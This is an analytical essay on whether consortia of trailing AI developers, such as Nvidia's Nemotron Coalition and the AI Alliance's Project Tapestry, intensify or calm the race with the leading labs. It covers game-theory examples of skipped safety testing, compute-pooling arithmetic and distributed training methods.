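# Catch-up consortia among second-tier AI firms and their effect on racing

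## What is a catch-up consortium, and why might it affect an AI race?

A catch-up consortium is an agreement among firms that trail the technological leaders to pool inputs or results to narrow the gap. In artificial intelligence, the inputs are mostly money, training data, skilled staff and compute (the specialised chips and electricity needed to train a large model). The results are trained models and the know-how behind them. The members remain separate companies and usually keep selling rival products. The chipmaker Nvidia leads one current consortium, which is developing Nvidia's Nemotron 4 models and includes the French AI developer Mistral and the search company Perplexity, according to IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

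A few companies build the most capable AI models, and they compete to be first. People have long worried that this competition pushes them to rush and skimp on safety work. Trailing firms that combine could add to the pressure by giving the leaders a stronger rival. They could also reduce it, because firms that build a model together no longer race each other to build it and must agree on how to test it and when to release it.

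### How a consortium differs from other arrangements

Members of a consortium pool some resources and keep the rest, so they still compete in areas their agreement doesn't cover. In a merger, the firms have one owner, and one management decides what to build and when to release it. A common form of consortium is what economists call a research joint venture, in which firms share research costs or results while still competing in the product market.

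A supplier contract is simpler than a consortium. A developer pays to rent data-centre capacity or to build on another company's model, and the supplier normally has no claim on what the developer makes with it. In a consortium, several parties contribute resources to a shared pool and several draw on it. The distinction is less clear when a chipmaker lends compute to a joint project and also sells chips to the participants.

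Trailing firms also benefit when a developer publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. But the leaders can download it too, and no one who does has to give anything in return. A consortium may well publish its joint model this way, as Nvidia and its partners plan to do, but they are a consortium because they work together before publication.

Some forums deal only with safety. Companies in them exchange test methods, incident reports or draft standards, but don't work together on capabilities. Nvidia also has a project close to this type, Model Risk Bench, which it released on the day it announced Nemotron 4. It is a framework for assessing the security, bias and data-protection risks of deploying a model, with contributions from Microsoft, Cisco and others. Such work gives firms something to agree on without speeding up their development. A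 consortium may do some of this but also speed up its members, as an open release does for many firms without giving them anything to agree on, so its effect on a race is hard to predict.

### Who leads and who trails in late 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, publishes a score called the Intelligence Index. Version 5, launched on October 27, 2026, combines nine tests. Office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each count for a quarter of the score. Tests with private questions or held-out answers make up 60% of the index, so it is harder for developers to train their models towards a good score.

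Three companies are ahead of the rest on this version of the Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first with 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 62, five points more than its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon has 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). A second-tier firm is any developer whose best models trail those of these three companies, whatever its size or wealth.

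| Developer | Model | Score, version 5 | Date of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | November 17 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | November 18 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | October 27 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 | November 9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | November 9 |
| Z.AI | GLM-5.3 | 32 | October 27 |

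Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, yet its Muse Wonder model scores 44 in Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), 21 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Meta also has a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, but it cannot have scored above 50 when version 5 of Artificial Analysis' index appeared, because Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google came next with 50. Some well-funded start-ups are further back. The forecasting site FutureSearch judged that Reflection AI, an American start-up, has the money and compute to train at scale, but that its first model is far behind both the leaders' models and the best open ones. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and had released no model when FutureSearch assessed it.

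The ranking is less stable than it looks in a table. Google was still a second-tier firm in September 2026, and it reached first place without a consortium. Its best model in September scored 41 on an earlier version of the index, 12 points behind OpenAI's, until a new release brought Google level with OpenAI, as described in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Four weeks later Google briefly held first place, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

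The choice of tests also affects how models rank. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reported that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the version of the index in use in mid-October, three points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that only one model did better. Two weeks later, on version 5, Meta's model was at least seven points below GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis had replaced or revised most of the tests, so the order could have reversed without either model changing. Even the order at the top depends on the benchmark. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology.

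These scores may also overstate the capabilities of trailing firms. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains its own capability index, notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than developers of proprietary models do. If so, the real gap between open and proprietary models is larger than the gap in scores. The broad division into leaders and second tier seems sound for now, but a difference of a few points, or a position held for a few weeks, is weak evidence of a firm's standing.

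### Racing, and what safety costs

Racing means developing faster, or with less spending on safety, than a firm would choose if rivals were not competing to be first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, gave an early account of why AI companies might race. Safety takes money and staff, both for testing and for research into how a system might fail or do harm. It also takes time, and a delay hurts a company more when the reward for being first is large. The first company to market can lock in customers and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its competitors do.

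In a made-up example, firms A and B are building the same product for a $10 billion market. Whoever releases first takes the whole market, and if they release together, they split it. Each can spend six months on safety tests or skip them. An untested product has a one-in-ten chance of a failure that would cost its maker $20 billion, so skipping the tests has an expected cost of $2 billion.

If both firms test, each earns $5 billion. If A skips the tests and B does not, A gets to market first and can expect $8 billion (10 minus 2), while B gets nothing. If both skip, they tie again and each can expect $3 billion (5 minus 2). A therefore does better by skipping, whether B tests (8 instead of 5) or skips (3 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both skip, and each can expect $2 billion less than if both had tested, not counting any harm to others.

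Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. Companies may sincerely want to be careful but fail to be, because a company that was careful alone would put itself at a disadvantage. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators give companies some incentive to be careful anyway. Askell and colleagues argue that these incentives are weaker in AI, partly because buyers can rarely tell how safe a complex model is.

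Askell and colleagues also acknowledge the weak point in their argument, which is that being first may not be worth much. Late entrants can copy the front-runner's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. AI companies could also be in a perpetual race, in which each tries to stay ahead and none finally wins. Askell and colleagues think their analysis still applies in that case, provided that being ahead brings at least a moderate advantage and no company's lead is yet entrenched.

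### Two opposed hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that a stronger challenger makes everyone hurry. If A has an eight-month lead in the earlier example, it can spend six months on tests and still release first. B has no reason to rush, because it would lose even without tests. But suppose B joins a consortium and cuts A's lead to three months. If A still tests, B can skip its own tests and release three months before A. A can prevent this only by skipping its tests too. The consortium has given both firms a new reason to skip tests. Askell and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, saying that the further ahead the front-runner is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed.

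The second hypothesis is that pooling calms the race in two ways. First, it reduces the number of racers. Suppose that A and B, level again, build a single model and both sell it. Tests now delay them equally, so neither can get ahead of the other by skipping them. Each expects $5 billion with tests and $3 billion without, so they test. Second, a joint project gives firms an opportunity to agree on safety. The members have to make some decisions about testing and release together, and people who work together may come to trust each other. Collaboration on shared research and engineering problems is one of the four strategies that Askell and colleagues recommend for making companies more willing to cooperate on responsible development.

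That recommendation does not necessarily extend to catch-up consortia, because Askell and colleagues had in mind cooperation across the industry. A catch-up consortium leaves out the leaders, who set the pace, and exists to help its members move faster. The two hypotheses can also both be true of the same agreement, since its members might race less against each other while together pushing the leaders harder.

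### What the answer depends on

Four quantities decide which effect is larger. The first three resemble variables in formal models of AI races.

One way a consortium might affect a race is by changing the number of independent racers, meaning firms that decide for themselves how much to test and when to release. Five firms that share data but train five models are still five racers. If they train one model together, they are one racer until each takes a copy, adapts it and hurries to sell it. A consortium can also increase the number of racers by bringing in firms that would otherwise have given up on building advanced models.

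Another is the capability gap, the distance between the leader's best model and the nearest rival's. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Anthropic leads OpenAI by three points, and Google is one point further back, so the leaders already put close pressure on each other. If a group of firms pooled resources and rose from 44 points to 50, that gap would not change, and it is hard to see why Anthropic would test less. The first hypothesis is more plausible if the consortium gets close to the top, or if one leader pulls well ahead of the others and the consortium closes the distance.

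The incentive to skip tests also depends on how much a firm loses by coming second. In the example the loser got nothing. Suppose instead that the first firm to release earns $6 billion and the second $4 billion. A firm that skips the tests to get ahead of a careful rival can now expect $4 billion (6 minus 2), less than the $5 billion it can expect if both test. If the rival skips, a firm that tests still earns $4 billion, against $3 billion if it skips as well. Both firms therefore test. A company like Meta, with large profits from other businesses, can survive second place more easily than a start-up that sells only AI. Pooling may also reduce the loss from coming second, if a member keeps a share in the joint model when one of its partners gets ahead.

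The last quantity is the safety standard that the members share. This could be a contract that forbids members from releasing the joint model until it has passed certain tests, or only a shared expectation that nobody will. Either would make members less afraid of being careful while other members are not, a fear that Askell and colleagues describe. Members would still have this fear about the leaders, which gives the group a reason to set its standard low. Without any shared standard, the least careful member can release a model that the others helped to make more capable.

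## Which AI firms are pooling resources, and what do they share?

The best-known attempt by trailing AI firms to build a model together is the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia (2026) announced on March 16 with eight founding members. Mistral and Reflection AI train large general-purpose models. Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, runs a platform for customizing models. Black Forest Labs makes image and video models, and Sarvam makes models for Indian languages. The other three mainly sell products that run on models. Cursor offers a coding tool, Perplexity offers a search engine, and LangChain offers software for building agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks).

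Only a few of the eight were plausible challengers to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google before the coalition. For the rest, it is a way to get a better model to build on.

### How the Nemotron Coalition divides the work

The first project is a base model, which has learned to predict text from a very large dataset but not yet to follow instructions or complete tasks. Nvidia and Mistral develop it together and train it on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's computing service. The other members are to help mainly with post-training, which teaches the model those skills, by supplying data, tests and knowledge of particular fields. Nvidia then publishes the model and uses it as the foundation for its Nemotron 4 family.

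Kari Briski, who runs Nvidia's work on generative AI software, said that firms pool resources because most organisations lack the time, expertise and compute to build a frontier model (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia expands open AI model portfolio and enlists partners for frontier development*, 2026).

The terms are loose. Nvidia wrote that members "may contribute" and listed what it expected from them. Some expectations are fairly concrete, such as Cursor providing evaluation datasets and a description of what programmers need from a model. Others are vague. Sarvam's chief executive promised "our support", and Murati said that Thinking Machines Lab was keen to support the coalition's mission. In the announcement, Nvidia did not say how much data, staff, compute or money would be involved, or who would own the joint work. It added a legal notice that the plans were not a commitment and could change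 at its sole discretion.

Four more companies had joined by June: the South Korean internet company Naver, H Company, Nous Research and Prime Intellect. Prime Intellect (2026) described its contribution in unusual detail, saying it brings more than 2,500 reinforcement learning environments. These are practice tasks, such as fixing a bug, that a model attempts and a program scores. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Prime Intellect argues that this stage has replaced base model training as the hard part of building a frontier open model.

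Nvidia had 55 environments of its own to offer, according to its *LLM Info*, so Prime Intellect's collection could be a large addition. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because one environment can hold many tasks, and Nvidia counts about 2 million tasks. Prime Intellect also sells a hosted service on which companies can adapt Nemotron models, and it will earn more from that service if Nemotron becomes popular.

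Nvidia also provides resources to the members. Prime Intellect used Nemotron datasets to train its own model, INTELLECT-3, though it did not need a coalition to do so. Nvidia has published more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text and about 50 million post-training examples, and Prime Intellect also releases its contributions under open licences. Much of the coalition's visible pool is therefore public. Because Anthropic or OpenAI could use all of this public material too, it narrows the gap only if trailing firms get more out of it than the leaders do.

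### What the coalition has delivered

No Nemotron 4 model was available by early December 2026. On December 1, Nvidia announced that the first, Nemotron 4 Super, would come in early 2027, almost a year after the coalition's launch. Two other sizes will follow, Ultra for more complex tasks and Lightning for routine ones at low cost. Nvidia's main claim is that Super will generate text up to five times faster while remaining accurate on coding and office work.

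The largest model in the family may be much bigger. In August, BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of a report by The Information, a technology news site. Nvidia employees had told The Information that the largest version would have at least 1 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and they thought Nemotron 4 could be ready as early as late autumn. Nvidia did not confirm these details. The employees said the goal was to challenge the best open models, a more modest aim than catching the three leaders.

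The membership has also changed. In December, DoNews, a Chinese news site, listed partners including Databricks, which sells data software, and three cybersecurity companies, CrowdStrike, ReversingLabs and Veracode. If none of the earlier members has left, the coalition now has at least 16 members besides Nvidia. The newer ones supply or use business software rather than develop frontier models. They may make Nemotron more useful to companies, but they add little to the group's ability to train a model that rivals the leaders'.

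It is also unclear what the members will own. Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in August under an open licence, and the model card, the document that describes a model to users, names only Nvidia as developer (Nvidia, 2026). If Nemotron 4 follows the same pattern, members will have the same right to use it as everyone else. They might still get early access or some influence over its design, and either could be worth a lot to a company that builds products on the model.

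### Members still build rival models

Coalition members still train their own models, and Nvidia never asked them to stop. In October 2026 Mistral introduced Mistral Large 4, a 1-trillion-parameter model. According to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026), Mistral trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. Later that month Mistral published the weights and described the model as the best open-weight one for coding.

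Reflection AI and Mistral, both founding members of the same coalition, released competing models on consecutive days. Reflection AI released Beam first. Mistral's launch material the next day included a chart of scores on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, which showed Mistral Large 4 at 62% and Beam at 44%.

The coalition adds a model to those its members were already building. It would have reduced the number of independent racers by one if Mistral had given up its own model to focus on the joint one. The joint project may take up some of Mistral's staff and attention, and its lessons may have helped with Mistral Large 4, but neither company has published enough to show how large these effects are.

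### Why a chip seller pays for other companies' models

Nvidia has more reason than a normal AI developer to fund open models. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, OpenAI and Anthropic make money by selling access to models that only they control, while Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Nvidia spends $1 billion on a model and gives it away. Companies then buy chips to adapt and run the model. If Nvidia keeps half of the extra sales as profit, it gets its money back once the model has led to $2 billion of extra sales. For this to happen, the model has to be good enough that many companies use it, though not necessarily better than Claude or GPT, and they have to run it on Nvidia's chips rather than someone else's.

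Nvidia can influence that last condition. The coalition trains its model on Nvidia's cloud, and Nvidia trained an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, entirely in a number format it had designed for its Blackwell chips. Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, regards the coalition as an attempt to bring open model development onto Nvidia's compute and tools. Briski gave Reuters a different reason for Nvidia's involvement, saying that every company and country needs open frontier models for security, innovation and a dependable foundation. Both reasons can be true, and the commercial one explains why a chip company in particular is paying for the work.

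Nvidia chose to pay for technology and staff it badly wanted rather than rely on pooling. In August 2026 it agreed to pay $6 billion to license the model-building software of Poolside, a start-up that makes coding models, and to hire 109 of its staff, according to *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026). The engineers are to work on Nemotron, according to a Korean news report, *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* (권, 2026). *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工* (杨), a Chinese report, adds that Nvidia also invested $1 billion in Poolside, which remains an independent company.

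Unlike a consortium, the purchase gives Poolside money rather than a share in a common project, and lets Nvidia decide what to do with what it bought. It is also Nvidia's only arrangement for Nemotron with a public price. Outsiders can't tell whether the coalition members' contributions are worth $10 million or $1 billion, but Nvidia evidently thought they were not enough.

The sponsor's interests also influence how the coalition is likely to affect a race. A chip seller profits from more developers and more computing, so it has no commercial reason to want fewer racers or a slower pace. But it has a reason not to push the leaders too hard, because they are among its largest customers. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, made this point in *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, published in his newsletter Interconnects. He thought Nvidia might cut back its open models if they competed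 too successfully with its customers' products. Nvidia might also lose the profits that pay for those models if the leading labs came to make their own chips, or Nemotron might succeed so well that Nvidia kept its chips and its best models for itself. In each case the other members would lose their main source of compute, and their agreement gives them no known protection against that.

### Project Tapestry

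The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition with more than 200 member organisations, is trying to build a model without a dominant sponsor. Under its plan, *Project Tapestry*, institutions in different countries would train one large model together. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, is the project's chief science adviser. He complains that people everywhere can download existing open-weight models but few have any say in how developers make them.

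Each participant keeps its own data and computers. It trains a copy of the shared model on its local data and sends back only the changed weights (the model's parameters). A central team merges the weights from all participants into an improved model and sends it out again. Participants can also add data to the common training set. In return, they may build and fully own their own versions of the model, which the AI Alliance calls sovereign derivatives.

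The group has only five members so far: BharatGen, an Indian project to build models for the country's languages; Monash University in Australia; Stony Brook University in the United States; and two companies, Flower Labs and Aitomatic. Three more organisations are joining for the current stage: OpenMined, Common Crawl and the GSMA, the trade body for mobile network operators.

On September 1, 2026, the project published its first results. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. AI Alliance acknowledged that the Indian site, which had more chips and a faster network than the Australian one, finished its data first and so took in only a couple of updates from its partner. The two sites therefore learned little from each other, which is a problem for any consortium whose members have very different resources. In another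 test, further training on material from a particular culture changed a model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

Tapestry's stated aim is to build a model that outperforms all others. It plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt larger runs in the first half of 2027. It would attempt a frontier-scale run in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if it finds enough compute, data and capital. In autumn 2026, the partners were still setting up a legal entity and rules for sharing data. Tapestry has defined its members' rights more clearly than the Nemotron Coalition has, but it has far less to share with them.

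### National and regional projects

Governments have set up superficially similar projects, but few involve competing firms building one model together. The closest is OpenEuroLLM, which started in February 2025. About twenty European universities, companies and computing centres are developing open models for European languages, with a budget of €37.4 million. Nvidia paid Poolside well over a hundred times as much. OpenEuroLLM's members do share work and computing time, but the project is too small to put much pressure on the leading companies.

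South Korea runs its effort as a contest between consortia. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI. Each lead company works with partners such as universities and smaller firms, and the state helps with chips and data. The ministry drops teams at successive reviews, so each team's members cooperate under strong pressure to beat the other teams. Naver's later decision to join the Nemotron Coalition shows that one company can belong to several pools at once.

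Japan's GENIAC programme, which the economy ministry launched in 2024, subsidises computing for selected developers and brings them together to exchange experience. Each developer still trains its own model rather than contributing to a joint one. The programme may increase the number of competing firms by keeping weaker ones in business.

In China, the model developer StepFun and chip makers including Huawei, Biren and Moore Threads formed the Model-Chip Ecosystem Innovation Alliance in July 2025. It aims to make Chinese models run well on Chinese chips, because American export controls restrict access to Nvidia's best products. The members are catching up, but mainly by making suppliers' and customers' products work together. They did not commit to training a shared model.

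### Which of these are catch-up consortia?

In a real pool, members should contribute something that takes them effort or money to provide, and several of them should be able to use the result. Pooling changes little about the race unless the members are firms that could otherwise compete near the frontier.

| Arrangement | Organiser | What participants share | Who can use the result | Assessment |
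|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Coalition | Nvidia | Data, tests and expertise; Nvidia adds compute | Anyone, after open release | Partial pool under one company's control |
| Project Tapestry | AI Alliance | Model weights and some data | Partners, who own their derivatives | Genuine pool, but tiny and with few AI firms |
| Nvidia's Poolside deal | Nvidia | Nothing; Nvidia buys a licence and hires staff | Nvidia | Purchase |
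| OpenEuroLLM | European research bodies, with EU funding | Research and computing time | Anyone, after open release | Public research pool |
| Korean model teams | South Korean government | Chips, data and staff within each team | Anyone, after open release | Rival consortia with state support |
| GENIAC | Japanese government | Experience; the state subsidises compute | Each developer | Subsidy |
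| Model-Chip Alliance | StepFun and Chinese chip makers | Engineering work on compatibility | Each member | Cooperation between suppliers and customers |

The Nemotron Coalition is the hardest to classify. Mistral's part in the base model and Prime Intellect's environments look like real contributions. For some other members, the only public evidence is a friendly statement in a press release, and a company may join for the publicity or to stay on good terms with its chip supplier. Part of the coalition is probably marketing. It is hard to judge how much, because Nvidia did not disclose at the launch how much compute it had set aside, how many people members lend to the project, or whether members may see the model before outsiders do.

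Nvidia also did not explain who decides when the joint model is safe enough to release. The March announcement mentions "evaluations", but these can measure usefulness as well as danger. Nvidia has other security projects, including the Open Secure AI Alliance, which it started in July 2026, but that alliance is separate from the group building the model.

### Will rising costs force more firms to pool?

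Lambert argued in April 2026 that today's consortia are early versions of something unavoidable. Lambert expects the cost of training any model that matters to rise from millions of dollars to billions. As the best models become more profitable, companies lose more by giving theirs away, so Lambert expects many companies to publish small models and ever fewer to publish strong ones. Meta had already shifted its attention from Llama, its family of open models, and Lambert doubted that Chinese start-ups such as Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai could keep paying for larger models.

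More businesses are coming to depend on open models and will want to secure a supply, especially if the leading labs keep their best systems from the public. No single one of these businesses could afford a frontier model, but many would pay a tenth or a fiftieth of the cost, which for a $5 billion model would be $500 million or $100 million each. Interconnects regards the Nemotron Coalition as one wealthy company's attempt to start such an arrangement, and expects others to share the cost eventually.

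A company could let the others pay and download the finished model for free. Lambert answers that paying members could influence the model's design, for example its size, or get it early enough to build tools around it. If these privileges are not worth $100 million, the consortium will have too few members to pay for the model. But if they are valuable enough, perhaps because members get the model many months early, the model will be less open than Lambert hopes.

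Events since April give mixed evidence. Poolside's founders told shareholders that they had lost a cluster of chips after failing to raise the $2 billion they needed for it within six weeks, 권 reported. That is the kind of financial pressure Lambert had in mind. But Mistral could still train a trillion-parameter model alone, using 4,000 chips for 60 days, or about 5.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $23 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Moonshot AI has not dropped out either, and its Kimi K3.1 Pro scores slightly above Meta's Muse Wonder on the Intelligence Index. One company can evidently still afford to build a strong open model, though not necessarily one that matches the leaders.

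Lambert mainly doubts whether a consortium could train a good model at all. Training takes concentration, and every part of the process has to fit the others. A developer with a clear goal can make decisions quickly, whereas a consortium has to serve members who want different things. Lambert's instinct is that such projects fail, and the prediction that one will emerge anyway depends on economic pressure outweighing this difficulty. The Nemotron Coalition largely avoids the problem because Nvidia is in charge, but this leaves the other members with little power over the model, including over how carefully Nvidia tests it.

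## Can pooling close the gap with the leaders?

Trailing firms can pool compute, data, models and know-how. Compute is the easiest to count, and simple arithmetic is enough to estimate how much pooling it can narrow the gap with the leaders.

### How much time pooled compute buys

The compute in the leaders' largest training runs grows by a roughly constant factor each year, g. A firm with a fifth of the leaders' compute is where the leaders were some time ago, and its lag is the time in which the frontier grows fivefold. If k firms with equal budgets train one model together instead of k separate models, their run is k times larger, and their lag shrinks by

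ln k / ln g years.

With fourfold annual growth, five equal firms gain 1.61 / 1.39, or about 1.2 years, by pooling. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, puts the latest measured growth rate a little higher, at 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. At fivefold growth, the same firms gain exactly one year.

| Equal budgets pooled | Gain if the frontier grows 4-fold a year | 5-fold | 6-fold |
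|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| 5 | 14 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 17 months | 15 months |

Five equal firms that pool their budgets gain a year on the leaders, but only once. After that, the consortium has to multiply its budget by five every year just to keep its new position. If it manages only threefold growth, it falls about a third of a year further behind each year (1 − ln 3 / ln 5) and loses the year it gained after about three years. Each new member also helps less than the last, and gaining a second year would take 25 equal firms in total.

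The formula also assumes that every firm gives up its own training run, which members of the Nemotron Coalition have not done. If five firms each put a fifth of their compute into a joint model, that model is no bigger than one of them could have trained alone.

Unequal budgets also make pooling harder. Suppose one firm has 10 units of compute and five others have 1 unit each. Pooling all 15 units moves each small firm forward by 20 months but the large one by only three. Because the large firm contributes most of the compute and gains the least, it may need another reason to join, such as Nvidia's interest in selling chips.

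The growth rate may fall. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months and extending them further no longer makes economic sense. If nothing replaced this source of growth, the rate would drop from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year, and the same five firms would gain 15 months. There is also plenty of compute to pool for now. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute is probably outside the top labs, though those labs' share may grow much larger within a few years.

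However, a consortium that is a year behind the leaders in compute may be further behind in capability. The leaders also improve their algorithms, so the consortium needs last year's methods as well as last year's compute to match the model they had then.

### Training one model at several sites

A consortium's chips usually sit in its members' own data centres, and ordinary training works poorly when chips are far apart. In the standard method, data-parallel training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different batch of text. It calculates a gradient, the direction in which the weights should change to predict that text better. The groups must average their gradients before they can update their copies and start on the next batch, so slow connections leave the chips idle. Training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over home internet connections would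 take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Each of M sites starts from the same weights, θ, and trains alone for H steps, ending with its own weights, θₘ. The sites then average how far they have moved:

Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ)

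They treat Δ as one large gradient and use it to update the shared weights. Every site then starts again from the new weights. With H = 100, the sites communicate a hundred times less often. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated this for a model with 405 billion parameters. To keep the chips busy half the time, ordinary training needed a connection of 126.5 gigabits per second between sites, and DiLoCo needed 2.

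The sites' copies of the model diverge while they train separately, which can make the final model worse. Charles and colleagues measured this with evaluation loss, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text it has not seen. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training at the largest sizes. The penalty seems to shrink as models grow, though perhaps not to zero, since with four copies it was 0.3% at 2.4 billion parameters and still 0.29% at 10 billion. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) also describes a loss of quality, at equal compute, as the number of sites or the time between exchanges increases.

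Even a small difference in loss takes a lot of compute to remove. Epoch AI concludes from the figures of Charles and colleagues that training across eight sites takes about 1.5 times as much compute as training at one site for the same result. On the same curve, five sites need about 1.4 times as much. Five pooled budgets are then equivalent to about 3.6 budgets at a single site, and the gain from pooling falls from twelve months to a little under ten.

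Members' chips also differ in speed, and in the original DiLoCo every site waits for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the waiting. Once a minimum number of sites have reported, a central program waits briefly for others and then updates the shared weights, with sites that have processed more text counting for more.

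They tested this with eight groups of Google chips from two generations, with the slowest group running 18% behind the fastest, and artificially added further differences in speed. When every group waited for the others, the system spent 84% of its time on useful work. When none waited, that rose to 100%, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the grace period, useful work stayed at 100% and the average score was 37.0. Such a method might help Project Tapestry, whose faster Indian site finished before it could learn much from its Australian partner.

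*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions. The connections ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centres can provide. Over fast private connections, Nvidia trained a much larger model, Nemotron-4 340B, in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart at over 96% of the speed of a single site.

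Pooling is hardest among strangers on the public internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained this way by up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Participants compressed their updates more than 146-fold before sending them. They exchanged data for 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of work, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

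Training across distant sites wastes only a small part of the compute. The bigger problem is how little compute these groups have. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, used about 5 × 10²³ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as much. There is also no reliable comparison yet of the dollar costs of centralised and decentralised training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls for standard comparisons and finds the promising results mostly among models of a few billion parameters.

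Distributed training does not favour trailing firms either. Google invented DiLoCo and trained its Gemini model across multiple sites, as Lockwood notes. The leaders can connect their own data centres without negotiating with partners. They may not need to connect sites on a large scale soon. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

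### Could Europe and its partners pool enough compute?

The most ambitious claim for pooling concerns countries rather than firms. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. The paper estimates that the US has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. It argues that the bridge powers could probably produce frontier models in the next few years with their existing, planned and achievable capacity, but that keeping up would probably take much more investment.

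One of the machines it lists is JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany with 24,000 AI chips. EUROPA, a consortium of the AI company Domyn and two Fraunhofer research institutes, has measured how fast a large model trains on it. The model had 952 billion parameters and used 32.8 billion of them for each token. Each chip processed about 1,300 tokens per second, according to *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026).

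That is about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second per chip (1,300 × 6 × 32.8 billion). If all 24,000 chips kept up this speed for 100 days, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of Grok 4's total. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that puts them 1.4 years behind Grok 4, which is already well over a year old. This estimate is also too generous, because EUROPA's measurements come from only 384 chips, and hundreds of projects share the machine.

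The planned capacity is much larger. Abecassis and colleagues expect five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, so at least 500,000 in total. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, already has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If each gigafactory chip is worth 2.5 H100s, all five sites together would have a third of Hyperion's capacity, which corresponds to a lag of about eight months. If each is worth one H100, the lag is about 15 months. Either way, the lag would be this short only if every chip at all five sites worked on the same model.

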